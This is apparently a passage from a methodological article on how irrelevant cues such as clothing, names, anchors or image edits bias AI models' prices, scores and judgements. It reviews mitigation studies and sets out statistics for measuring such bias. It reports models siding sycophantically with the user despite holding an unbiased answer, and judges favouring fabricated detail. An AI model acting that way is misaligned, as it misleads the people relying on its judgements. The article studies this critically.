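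However, the affiliation should add little for a reviewer who has the whole paper. The models' assumptions about universities may also be wrong. When Howell and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4.1 nano, write CVs for the same invented authors, it gave tenure far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is more common at universities that do less research. And a journal may want reviewers to ignore the affiliation even if it is informative, just as employers are legally required to ignore some informative facts about applicants. The journal can ensure this by hiding the author's name and university from the model, without having to determine how informative they are.

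In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which of two business models was more likely to succeed and added a sentence naming an investor. Compared with the unknown name of one of the researchers, Peter Thiel's name shifted the probability of choosing a business model by 12.7 percentage points and Elon Musk's by 13.2.

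Camuffo and colleagues call this contamination by an irrelevant cue, but the cue is relevant to the question they asked. A rich and experienced backer brings money and contacts, which make a business more likely to succeed, and probably turned down other proposals first. Asking which proposal was better *written* would have been a fairer test, since the backer's name has no bearing on that. The experiment also used only one pair of business models, with 20 repetitions per name, the same weakness as the study of a single necklace. Other changes to the prompt had far larger effects. Asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the founder moved the result by 85 points.

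### Judging pictures, and answers about pictures

A picture's general appeal can influence judgements of its narrower qualities. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, asked five vision-language models about the quality of photographs and compared the answers with human ratings. Relative to people, all five models gave too much weight to colourfulness and too little to sharpness. In one large collection, colourfulness was almost uncorrelated with the human ratings (−.02), while sharpness correlated with them at .60. Colourfulness was therefore not a useful cue to quality in those photographs, although it might be in others.

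On that collection, the models' answers correlated with human opinion at .54 to .80, but simple probes of the last layer reached .84 to .91, so the models had better information than their answers reflected. Li and colleagues then rewrote a single neuron in that layer, and the correlation for the answers rose by .10 to .22 in four of the five models. Since this changed only the last step, much of the error must arise there rather than in how the model processes the photograph.

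A person's attractiveness can affect the score given to their portrait. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, showed 47 people sets of four faces, all supposedly made by AI, and asked them to rank the images. Two faces in each set were real photographs. People tended to give the higher rank to whichever of these two faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image fidelity. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

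Developers train scoring models on rankings like these and then use the scores to improve image generators. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences (.49 to .68). They tested one model on real photographs and found a correlation of .35. Attractive people may have better portraits, with more flattering light or more retouching, so some of that correlation could be legitimate. The researchers also asked an image generator for "an unattractive face" and used one of the scoring models to steer it. The average attractiveness of its faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

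Attractiveness can be a good reason to prefer an image, but it is irrelevant to whether the image matches its description. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked eight VLMs to judge that match for 500 generated images, given the instructions used to make them. It altered the images in ways that left their content unchanged. Some changes affected only brightness or framing, while others added marks or words, much like the ratings printed on street photographs in Shalankin's study. Scores usually went up, often by a few per cent but sometimes by far more, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. A beauty filter had no consistent effect, raising the average score in four models and lowering it in the other four.

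Brightening a picture of two balloons doesn't make it match a request for three any better. But Hwang and colleagues didn't check whether the altered images' scores agreed less well with human scores than the originals' scores did. Some changes might have helped a judge detect an object it had missed, and the higher score would then be a correction.

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) also tested the opposite failure, in which a score should change but doesn't. Their benchmark has 1,804 samples, most of which consist of a picture, a question and an answer that the judge scores from 1 to 10. In some trials, they blacked out the picture or deleted the question, then measured the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop. For example, a drop from 9 to 7 is 2 points out of a possible 8, or 25%.

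Across the 26 judges, scores fell by an average of only 29% without the picture and 32% without the question, and by 55% without either. With both missing, GPT-5.1's scores fell by just 20%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 99%. Fluency and detail are perhaps weak evidence that an answer is correct, but a judge with neither the question nor the picture cannot check it. Letting three of the judges decline to score made little difference to the overall results. Models trained specifically as judges also had this problem.

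Lee and colleagues measured how stable scores were after changes that should not matter, such as altered colours, on a scale where 1 means that the score never moves. The average for visual changes was .835, which means an average shift of about 1.3 points for an answer that first received a 9. The measure counts shifts in both directions, including ordinary variation between runs, so it doesn't show how much of the shift is bias.

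Judges may neglect the image because they can do fairly well without it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked VLMs which of two answers about an image was better and compared their choices with people's. On two benchmarks, removing the image lowered the judges' accuracy by less than five percentage points. The judges tended to pick the more informative answer, the one with more explanation and detail. When people had preferred the less informative answer, usually because the other one was wrong, the judges' accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower on one of the benchmarks.

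Detail is a useful cue to quality, and the judges' instructions explicitly told them to consider it. On that same benchmark, people preferred the more informative answer about 68% of the time, so always choosing it would have been right slightly more often than any of the six judges that Zou and colleagues tested both with and without the image. The judges err when they continue to rely on detail even though the picture contradicts it. In one example, a VLM correctly replied that a photograph of a park didn't reveal the park's name, but as a judge, the same model preferred an answer that had made one up.

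## Attempts to reduce the bias

To try to reduce bias in a model's valuations, researchers can change the instruction, the form of the answer, the information the model sees, or the model itself. They have tested all four approaches, but mostly on factual questions, forecasts and quality scores rather than prices.

### Telling the model to ignore a cue

Telling a model to ignore a cue leaves the cue in the prompt, so the model has to produce the answer it would have given if the cue were absent. In the necklace study, telling Claude to disregard clothing and setting lowered the ratio of its formal prices to its yard prices by only about a quarter.

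Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, had even less success reducing bias from numbers. They took their questions from a prediction game, including one about the temperature in Ottawa on the day of a beer festival. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older models, a useful fact, such as the previous Sunday's temperature of 68°F. In some runs they also included a prediction of 60°F or 76°F from one of the game's experts.

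On the 12 questions with expert predictions, Lou and Sun tried telling the models to ignore the prediction, to reason step by step, to state general principles first, or to review their own answer. None of these produced a significant improvement. Their averages for GPT-4o imply a median anchoring index (the plain version) of about 0.95 with no remedy, 0.97 with the instruction to ignore the prediction, and 0.94 with step-by-step reasoning, which means the model nearly copied the expert in all three cases.

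This result is better evidence that the instruction fails to reduce the bias than that step-by-step reasoning does. An expert's forecast is informative, so a model that reasons carefully may well follow it. Following it is clearly an error only when the user has asked the model not to. The instruction's wording may not have helped either, because telling the model to ignore an expert's number reminded it that the number came from an expert.

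Huang and colleagues had more success with reasoning, which reduced anchoring on their SynAnchors questions more than any other remedy they tried, though none eliminated it. The two results are compatible, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o reasoned only because they were prompted to, while newer models have been trained extensively to reason. Reasoning can also show that a slot machine is irrelevant to a question about pelicans, but it can't determine next Sunday's temperature. It doesn't work in every case, as the ratings printed on Shalankin's street photographs shifted scores whether or not the model reasoned.

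Current models can follow an instruction to ignore something when the task is clear. In another experiment, Jhang told models how an everyday situation had turned out and asked what probability they would have given that outcome beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about 46 percentage points higher than its real predictions without an instruction to ignore the outcome, and 2.3 points lower with one. The model may have interpreted the version without the instruction as asking how likely the outcome was now that it had happened, so some of the 46-point gap may not be bias. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly needed the instruction. Its answers were 0.8 points too high without it and 3.2 points too low with it.

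General warnings have mixed effects. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested advice such as to rely only on objective facts on three older models. The advice made the models' choices from a list depend much less on an option's position, a gain of 40.5 points on a 100-point scale. But on judgement tasks, which include anchoring, the models' answers matched their unbiased answers 4.4 points less often. Those tasks cover several biases, so the loss may not apply to anchoring.

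### Asking for several estimates

The average of several guesses by one person can be more accurate than a single guess because some of the errors cancel out. However, averaging would not remove the effect of an anchor that pulls every guess the same way. Jhang tested this by asking models for either one answer or five estimates with weights, which he then averaged.

The table shows the average anchoring index on 50 factual questions.

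| Model | Random number, one answer | Random number, five estimates | "Reliable source", one answer | "Reliable source", five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
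| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude clearly gave a number more weight when its source was reliable. Their answers barely moved towards random numbers, but moved almost halfway towards the same numbers when they came from a reliable source. The low figure for gpt-oss-120b is much weaker evidence of resistance to random numbers, because its interval runs from −0.92 to 0.97, compared with −0.07 to 0.10 for Claude.

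Whether "almost halfway" is too far depends on how accurate the model is without an anchor. In a pilot without anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini with high reasoning each gave the right answer about 80% of the time. An estimator that accurate should hardly move towards a source that is off by a factor of 1.5, and Gemini's index for the reliable source was only 0.01. GPT-6.1 Sol may therefore give too much weight to anything labelled reliable, which would matter if a seller wrote "professionally appraised at $400" beside a necklace.

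Asking for five estimates did little to reduce anchoring on random numbers. The only detectable fall was 0.05, for Gemini with high reasoning. Qwen3-8B's fall from 0.95 to 0.34 could be chance, because its single answers varied so much.

The results for framing were more surprising. In a later experiment, Jhang gave four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, problems that stated either success rates or failure rates, and problems that required updating a probability given new evidence. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

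| What the prompt asked for | Error on framing problems | Gap between the two wordings | Error on updating problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 7.89 | 9.22 | 5.05 |
| Arithmetic in steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Several candidates | 0.08 | 0.16 | 7.75 |
| Several candidates with weights | 2.13 | 4.04 | 10.51 |

Asking for weights made every error larger than asking for candidates alone. Jhang took the candidates from the weighted format and averaged them equally, and the framing error changed by only 0.05 points, which ruled out bad weights as the explanation. The request for weights must therefore have changed the candidates, although the experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps the request implies that the answer is uncertain, so the model offers a range of guesses when it could have calculated the answer.

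On the framing problems, weighted candidates still had a lower average error than single answers, but only because Gemma's error fell by 31.5 points. For the other three models, weighted candidates increased the error by an average of 2.8 points.

Working through the arithmetic was the best format for both kinds of problem, but only because a formula could solve them. No formula gives the price of a second-hand necklace, so these results give little reason to expect the same benefit in valuation.

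### Withholding the cue

A model can't react to a cue it never receives. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this on disputes between the user and another person, in which models tend to side with the user. The models could put the dispute to a copy of themselves without saying which side was the user's, but they rarely did, and when they did, they often gave the copy too little information.

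Christian and Mazor wrote the blinded prompts themselves, replacing "My side" and "Their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They then showed each model its copy's answer to the blinded prompt. The Qwen model followed the copy in 85% of cases and the GPT model in 79%. Both still favoured the user to a statistically significant degree, but much less than with any of the shallower interventions in the study.

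Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes sided with the user knowingly, since they had an unbiased answer in front of them. "Knowingly" may be too strong, because the model still had the original prompt, with the user's side marked, and could have been swayed by it again. Either way, a program could avoid the problem by reporting the blinded copy's answer directly. For the necklace, it would crop the photograph, ask for a price in a fresh session and never show that price to a model that had seen the blazer.

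Withholding a cue completely is often difficult. Deleting the name from a résumé leaves gendered phrases, which Keita and colleagues found could affect salaries. Cropping the wearer out of a necklace photo also removes the neck, which shows how long the chain is. Image normalisation, which makes pictures more uniform before a model compares them, reduced the advantage of staged pictures but did not eliminate it.

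The opposite approach is to add better evidence, so that the cue matters less. Adding a published car valuation or a candidate's previous pay to the prompt made GPT-4's offers almost identical across names. Lou and Sun tried a cruder version by giving GPT-4 both experts' predictions at once. On eight of the 12 questions, the two predictions lay on either side of the model's original answer, and its new answer was very close to the original. On the other four, both predictions erred in the same direction, and so did the model's new answer. One of these answers rose from 234,700 with no prediction to about 454,000 with both.

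The effects of the two numbers evidently cancel only when one is too high and the other too low. A buyer who wants to offset an inflated asking price with a low price must already have some idea of what the item is worth.

### Changing the model

*CogBias* also tested *activation steering*, which alters a model's hidden states while it runs. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one encouraged a mental shortcut and the other warned against it. They averaged the difference between the resulting hidden states to get a direction *v*, and then subtracted a multiple of it at one layer:

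*h*′ = *h* − α*v*,

where *h* is the original hidden state and α sets the strength.

At the best settings, steering cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. But the learned directions worked only 1.6% better than random ones, so most of the reduction may come from disturbing the model in general rather than from removing a bias. Steering against judgement biases also lowered Qwen's performance on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points, but Llama's by less than one. The learned directions in the two models were almost unrelated, so each new model would need its own.

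Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the median residual halo in Sunkavalli's small test, but it multiplies the number of calls. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) instead trains a judge to score all the criteria in one call as it would score them separately. The judge writes a joint evaluation, and a slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each part given only the relevant criterion. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's, so it needs no human labels.

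On questions about scientific research, Qwen3-8B's verdicts from judging the criteria together and separately originally matched on every criterion for only 22% of answers. Training raised this to 59%. However, greater consistency is not quite the same as a weaker halo effect. In one example from the study, judging the criteria together raised an answer's comprehension score from 3 to 4 but lowered its factuality score from 3 to 2. The criteria interfered with each other, but a halo effect would have moved both scores in the same direction.

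*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) addressed judges' tendency to trust a fluent answer over the picture. Park, Choi and colleagues took correct answers about images and made two altered versions of each. One changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, but kept the reasoning plausible, and the other had both a wrong detail and bad reasoning. Using about 3,000 such sets, they rewarded a judge for ranking the correct answer first and the worst one last.

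Before training, the judge Flex-Judge-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer over one with an altered detail in 23.5% of cases. Training reduced this to 14.3%. Much of the improvement came from cases in which the judge could describe the picture correctly when asked directly but still accepted the false description. These fell from 14.1% to 7.6%.

The test used the same kind of alteration as the training, so the gain may be smaller for other errors. On a broader benchmark, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores rose from .404 to .466. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples, training on ordinary preference data raised the correlation to .454, and training on the altered answers with the ranking reward raised it to .476. Most of the improvement may therefore come from extra training of any reasonable kind.

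### When less sensitivity makes valuations worse

Park and colleagues trained their judge model to rely more on the image. Most other remedies make a model rely less on certain information, which can also remove legitimate evidence.

Reducing interference between criteria may also remove helpful context. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of criteria for medical conversations when it judged them together, but on only 72.9% when it judged them separately. Training it to imitate its separate verdicts lowered the joint figure to 73.1%. Related criteria may have helped the small model understand what each one meant, although GPT-4.1 can be wrong and the joint figure did not fall for the other three models tested. The paper acknowledges that its method can't distinguish helpful context from harmful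 interference.

An employer should withhold a candidate's race from the model even if it is informative, because the law forbids using it. Whether to withhold the setting of a necklace's photograph depends on how informative the setting is and how badly the model overreacts to it. The appraiser in the first section priced the necklace at $137.50 in a formal photograph and $62.50 in a plain one. If those are the right average prices and half of all photographs are formal, an appraiser who never sees the setting can do no better than to price every necklace at $100. That is $37.50 too low for formal photographs and $37.50 too high for plain ones.

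Suppose instead that fine jewellery is less common in formal photographs, and the right average price there is only about $79. A model that still answers $137.50 is about $59 too high for those photographs. If the setting were hidden, the model would give a single price of about $71, which is off by only $8 in either direction. The model's answers, and therefore its context ratio of 2.2, are the same in both cases, but hiding the setting is harmful in the first and clearly worthwhile in the second.

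## How to measure context bias reliably

A company that prices second-hand jewellery from photographs might want to know whether a wearer's smart clothes raise its model's price estimates. The necklace study suggests they could, but its photographs differed in several ways at once. A more reliable test changes one thing at a time, covers many items, and includes conditions for which the researcher already knows the right answer.

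### Building the comparison

The first step is to choose one cue to vary, such as a blazer, and keep everything else fixed. The same person wears the same chain once with a blazer and once with a plain T-shirt, in the same pose, against the same wall and under the same lights. Lee also proposes using several wearers and jewellery from several price tiers. Each item needs four photographs.

| Photograph | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
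|---|---|---|
| Chain alone on a plain surface (neutral condition) | A typical selling price | Baseline error |
| Person in a plain T-shirt | Chain alone | The effect of a wearer, who also shows the chain's size |
| Same person in a blazer | Plain T-shirt | The effect of the blazer |
| Same person in a nearly identical T-shirt (placebo) | Plain T-shirt | How far the price moves when nothing relevant changes |

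Researchers can easily forget to include a control image of someone wearing the chain with a plain T-shirt, which shows no sign of status. Grok priced the chain higher whenever someone wore it, so without this control a researcher could mistake the effect of having any wearer for an effect of smart clothes.

The placebo is needed because almost any change to the input can slightly change a model's answer. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of AI judges a packet of facts about each research proposal they were scoring. The facts slightly changed the gap between the versions' scores, but packets of irrelevant facts had a similar effect. If swapping one grey T-shirt for another changes the price by 10%, then a 10% rise with the blazer is not evidence that blazers in particular affect the price.

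These photographs can't show whether a higher price is an error, because a blazer is some evidence about the chain. A second arm of the experiment therefore repeats every photograph with a prompt that states the chain's maker, model and metal. If those facts fully identify the chain, the ratio of blazer to T-shirt prices should be 1. The prompt should leave out the price, because the language model could copy it.

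If the ratio is 2.0 without the facts and 1.3 with them, the remaining 1.3 is hard to defend. The rest of the effect seems to depend on uncertainty about the chain, but it may still be too large, and only data on real listings could show whether it is. The model may also discount the stated facts, as a buyer might discount a seller's claims. Asking about the material in separate sessions would help check this, because if the model still treats gold as possible, the blazer is still informative about the material.

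Each price should come from a fresh session, since the context effect on Claude's prices shrank by more than half when one conversation contained two photographs. Before collecting any data, the researcher should write down the prompts, the comparisons and the rules for excluding answers. The conditions should be run in random order so that a change made by the provider doesn't affect only one of them.

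### Checking that the test works

A test may find no effect because it can't detect one. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked its hiring benchmark for this problem with two dummy models. One took 25 points off the score of every candidate whose name is associated with Black women, and the other treated all candidates alike. The software had to report a gap for the first model and a gap of exactly zero for the second.

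A researcher can test the analysis by planting a known effect, such as multiplying the recorded blazer prices by 1.25, and checking whether the analysis reports a 25% rise. The planted effect should be about as small as the effects in dispute. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their rankings of emergency patients, they reliably recovered the large ones but not the small ones.

This check tests the analysis but not whether the model used the picture. Testing that requires a visible change that ought to raise the price, such as a legible solid-gold hallmark on the clasp. If the price doesn't move, the model may be missing details in the photograph, and finding no effect of the blazer would be weak evidence that the model is free of context bias.

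### Turning prices into a ratio

Average shifts in dollars mostly reflect the expensive items. If a blazer doubles a chain's estimated price, it adds $20 to a $20 chain and $2,000 to a $2,000 chain, but this same proportional bias produces equal shifts on a log scale. Logs also limit the influence of a single extreme estimate. If three sessions give $50, $50 and $400, the ordinary mean is $167, but averaging the logs and converting back gives the geometric mean, $100.

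The context ratio and its 95% interval are then

ratio = exp(*d*)

interval = exp(*d* ± 1.96 × √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)),

where *d* is the mean log price with the cue minus the mean log price without it, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the log prices in the two conditions, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sessions. For Kimi K3's formal and flat-lay photographs, *d* is 0.826 and the square root is 0.187, which gives a ratio of 2.28 with an interval from 1.58 to 3.30. Lee's bootstrap interval, 1.55 to 3.29, is almost the same.

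Quality scores from 1 to 10 have a fixed top and bottom, so plain differences usually suit them better than ratios.

### How many sessions

The number of sessions depends on how much a model's price varies when it sees the same photograph again. Kimi's geometric mean for the formal photograph has an interval from $72.40 to $147.30, based on ten sessions. A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide on the log scale, so

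standard error = ln(147.3/72.4) / 3.92 = 0.18

*s* = 0.18 × √10 = 0.57.

To detect a ratio *r* with 80% power at the 5% level, each photograph needs

*n* = 2*s*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *r*)²

sessions. For a ratio of 1.25 this is 2 × 0.57² × 7.85 / 0.0498, or about 103. With only ten sessions per photograph, the smallest ratio the test could reliably detect is about 2. Lee suggests 30 or more for a replication, which would bring that down to about 1.5.

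The formula assumes the same spread in both conditions, but Kimi's prices varied much less for the flat-lay photograph than for the formal one. The flat-lay interval, $41.70 to $50.20, implies a spread of about 0.15. With a spread of 0.57 for the formal photograph and 0.15 for the flat-lay, about 56 sessions per photograph would be enough. Running about 66 sessions for the formal photograph and 18 for the flat-lay would require fewer in total, because it puts more sessions where prices vary more.

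A spread estimated from ten sessions is also rough. If log prices follow a normal distribution, the data are compatible with a true spread from about 0.4 to 1.05, so the number of sessions needed could be anywhere from about 50 to 340, rather than 103. The spread differs between models too, and was only about 0.2 for GPT-5.6's formal prices. A larger pilot for each model is therefore worthwhile.

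Testing whether the stated facts reduce the blazer's effect takes twice as many sessions per photograph as measuring the effect itself, if the aim is to detect a change by a factor of 1.25. This is because the test compares two ratios and so involves four averages instead of two.

### Why more sessions cannot replace more objects

The 103 sessions would give a precise answer about one chain. The company wants to know about jewellery in general, and the blazer may matter more for some pieces than for others. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true log ratio from one object to the next. With *K* objects and *n* sessions per photograph of each, the variance of the average log ratio is

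*t*²/*K* + 2*s*²/(*Kn*).

Running more sessions shrinks only the second term. The table uses *s* = 0.57 and an invented value of *t* = 0.3. With that *t*, about two-thirds of objects have a true ratio within a factor of 1.35 of the typical one. The 95% interval runs from the estimated ratio divided by the number in the last column to the estimated ratio multiplied by it.

| Objects | Sessions per photograph | Variance from objects | Variance from sessions | Interval factor |
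|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0900 | 0.0065 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0900 | 0.0006 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0090 | 0.0065 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0045 | 0.0065 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0065 | 1.20 |

Running ten times as many sessions on one necklace barely reduces the uncertainty, while spreading the original 100 sessions over ten objects removes most of it. Detecting an average ratio of 1.25 with 80% power requires a variance of at most about 0.0063. With 14 objects or fewer, the variation between objects alone exceeds that limit, however many sessions are run. With 35 objects, five sessions per photograph would be enough.

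A study of one object can't estimate *t*, so the intervals in the necklace study include only the second term. They would be just as narrow if the next necklace showed no effect. Wearers and blazers raise the same problem. A test with 35 chains and one blazer may only measure the effect of that particular blazer.

A *mixed-effects model* handles these sources of variation together. In its simplest form,

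ln(price) = baseline + item + (average effect + item's own departure) × cue + noise,

where the cue is 1 for the blazer and 0 for the T-shirt. The exponential of the average effect is the context ratio, and the standard deviation of the departures is *t*. Further terms can allow for wearers and blazers. A common mistake is to allow each item its own baseline price but not its own response to the cue. The model then treats repeated sessions on a few items as if they were evidence about many, and its interval comes out too narrow.

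### Many comparisons and claims of no effect

Dividing the highest average price by the lowest gives a ratio above 1 even if the background makes no difference, and the ratio grows with the number of backgrounds tested. With the spread in Kimi's prices and ten sessions per background, chance alone would typically make the highest average about 1.6 times the lowest for six backgrounds, and about 1.2 times for two.

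In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues mistakenly compared the range of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated runs. They got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it as evidence of substantial disparity. But if the groups don't differ and the noise is normally distributed, the expected ratio is already 2.25. Comparing the range across groups with the range of six noisy answers instead reduced the number of test conditions that seemed to show a disparity from 32 of 40 to 10.

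Testing each background separately creates a related problem, because one in 20 tests of a nonexistent effect will be significant at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Vohra and Ravikiran used for their 36 contrasts, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/*m*, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. Ten of the necklace study's twelve comparisons pass. The stricter Bonferroni method requires each p-value to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and nine pass. Planning for that threshold would raise the number of sessions needed from 103 to about 181.

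A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that it often means only that the test lacked resolution. To claim that a cue has no important effect, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. The researcher sets a margin, such as a ratio between 1/1.1 and 1.1, then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out effects beyond either end. In practice, the 90% interval has to lie entirely within the margin.

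The result can depend heavily on the margin. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, found that American and Chinese models had equivalent average bias scores with a margin of 0.1, but not with 0.08. It is therefore best to set the margin in advance, based on what would matter to a buyer or seller. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also recommends reporting the tightest margin that the data support. For a price ratio, this is

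exp(|*d*| + 1.645 × standard error).

Two results from the necklace study show why this is useful. Claude's ratio of yard to flat-lay prices was 0.99 (0.90 to 1.09), and Grok's ratio of formal to yard prices was 1.23 (0.82 to 1.78). Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. But Claude's tightest margin is about 1.10, so its data rule out all but a small effect of the yard photograph on its price for that chain. Grok's tightest margin is about 1.70, so its data rule out only large effects.

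Establishing equivalence takes many sessions when prices vary a lot. With Kimi's spread of 0.57 in both conditions, showing that a ratio lies within 10% of 1 would take more than 600 sessions per photograph, even if the true ratio were exactly 1.

### Running people on the same photographs

A comparison with humans needs the same photographs and wording and, ideally, participants who price jewellery for a living. Each person should see only one version of each item, because seeing both the blazer and the T-shirt would reveal the study's purpose and invite a direct comparison. The researcher can then calculate the context ratio for people as for the model.

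If the ratio is 1.4 for people and 2.0 for the model, the model's is about 1.43 times as large. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes an equivalence test for this comparison, which checks whether the model's effect and the human effect differ by less than a chosen margin. People's prices will probably vary more than one model's, so the human sample may have to be larger.

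### Refusals and missing prices

Dropping sessions without a price is safe only if the missing prices would have resembled the others. In the necklace study, GPT-4o refused nine or ten of every ten ordinary requests to price the chain when someone was wearing it. It refused only one of ten for the yard photograph when the prompt included an instruction to disregard clothing and setting. Analyzing only its usable prices would therefore mostly compare the few sessions that produced a price in one condition with nearly all the sessions in another.

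In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found a similar pattern when asking gpt-oss-120b to divide points between members of two groups. The model refused 23.8% of requests in one condition, but only 2.5% when the prompt added a sentence giving it an agreeable personality and 1.9% when the added sentence gave it a disagreeable one. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as formatting errors, because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones. Researchers should read a sample of the failed answers before classifying them.

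A simple check is to fill in the missing prices with pessimistic values. GPT-5.6 gave usable prices for the formal photograph in seven of about ten sessions, and its context ratio was 1.96. If the three missing prices had all equalled its flat-lay average of $31, the ratio would have been about 1.6, so the effect would be smaller but still present.

Refusals are also results. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time Guey and colleagues asked it to choose between two job candidates who differed only in their names. Scoring these refusals as unbiased would reward a model for not answering, and excluding them would hide what may be the right response. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting the refusal rate as a separate outcome alongside the bias score.

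### When a different test gives a different answer

Two careful tests, each using one cue and one task, may give different results. Guey and colleagues ran ten published or newly built tests of gender bias in occupations on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The tasks included describing invented people, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and choosing between job candidates. The models nearly always gave neutral answers on two of the tests, but the other eight detected bias.

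That count somewhat overstates the evidence, because Guey and colleagues averaged the size of each model's bias score regardless of direction, and random noise alone makes such an average positive. In five of the eight tests, the direction of the bias was also stable when the researchers resampled the questions, which is firmer evidence.

There was almost no agreement between the eight tests on which of the nine models were most biased (Kendall's *W* = 0.07, p = .83, on a scale from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for perfect agreement). With this number of tests and models, only a *W* above about 0.23 would have been significant, so weak agreement remains possible. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Models tended to favour women when choosing a candidate, but followed male stereotypes when describing people freely.

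One explanation is that each test was too short to separate such similar models. Guey and colleagues checked this by adding six older or smaller models. The most reliable test they could rerun then became more consistent (the correlation between its two halves rose from .39 to .71), but the tests still didn't agree on how to rank the models. The tests therefore probably measure different things, although this check didn't include the two most reliable tests overall.

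Longer tests would still help. If a test has reliability *r*, the *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the factor by which it must grow to reach a target reliability *R*:

*R*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *R*)].

Raising the reliability of the 40-item test from .39 to .80 takes about 6.2 times as many items, or 248. A company choosing between two models by their context ratios should ask whether the ranking would hold with another set of photographs. It should also test the task it will use, because a model that is overly influenced by a blazer when stating a price may not be when choosing between two listings.

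The choice of cue matters as much as the choice of task. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), three models answered 14.8 million requests for salary, health and legal advice. The prompts indicated the user's race through a name, African American dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues clearly gave opposite results, one suggesting better outcomes for Black users and another suggesting worse. The result of an audit with a single cue would have differed from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but the disagreement shows that a single cue is weak evidence.

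Part of the reason is that the models often didn't pick up the cue. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases after an explicit statement, but in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases from a name, depending on the list of names. The cues also changed other things, such as how complex the prompt's language was, and this affected the answers.

For the jewellery test, this means using several signs of status, such as a smart blazer, an expensive watch and an elegant room, and reporting a separate ratio for each. In separate sessions, the researcher can ask the model to describe the wearer's clothes. If the model doesn't recognise the blazer as smart, a ratio of 1 is not evidence that its valuations are robust to status cues.

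### Versions, temperature and familiar test items

A result applies to the model version that produced it. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of them one identical score, and 59% of the proposals in its predecessor's top 30% dropped out of the new top 30%. The new version still wrote a different, specific comment on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed the problem with the scores. When the same two versions reviewed code, the newer one could still distinguish good code from bad.

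Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before switching model versions. If the new scores cluster at one value, nobody should use them. If the order of the items changes more than it does when the same version scores them twice, everything needs to be scored again. If only the average has moved, a simple correction is enough. A pricing company could do the same with a fixed set of photographs, including blazer and T-shirt pairs, because clothing might affect a new version's prices more even if the average price stays the same.

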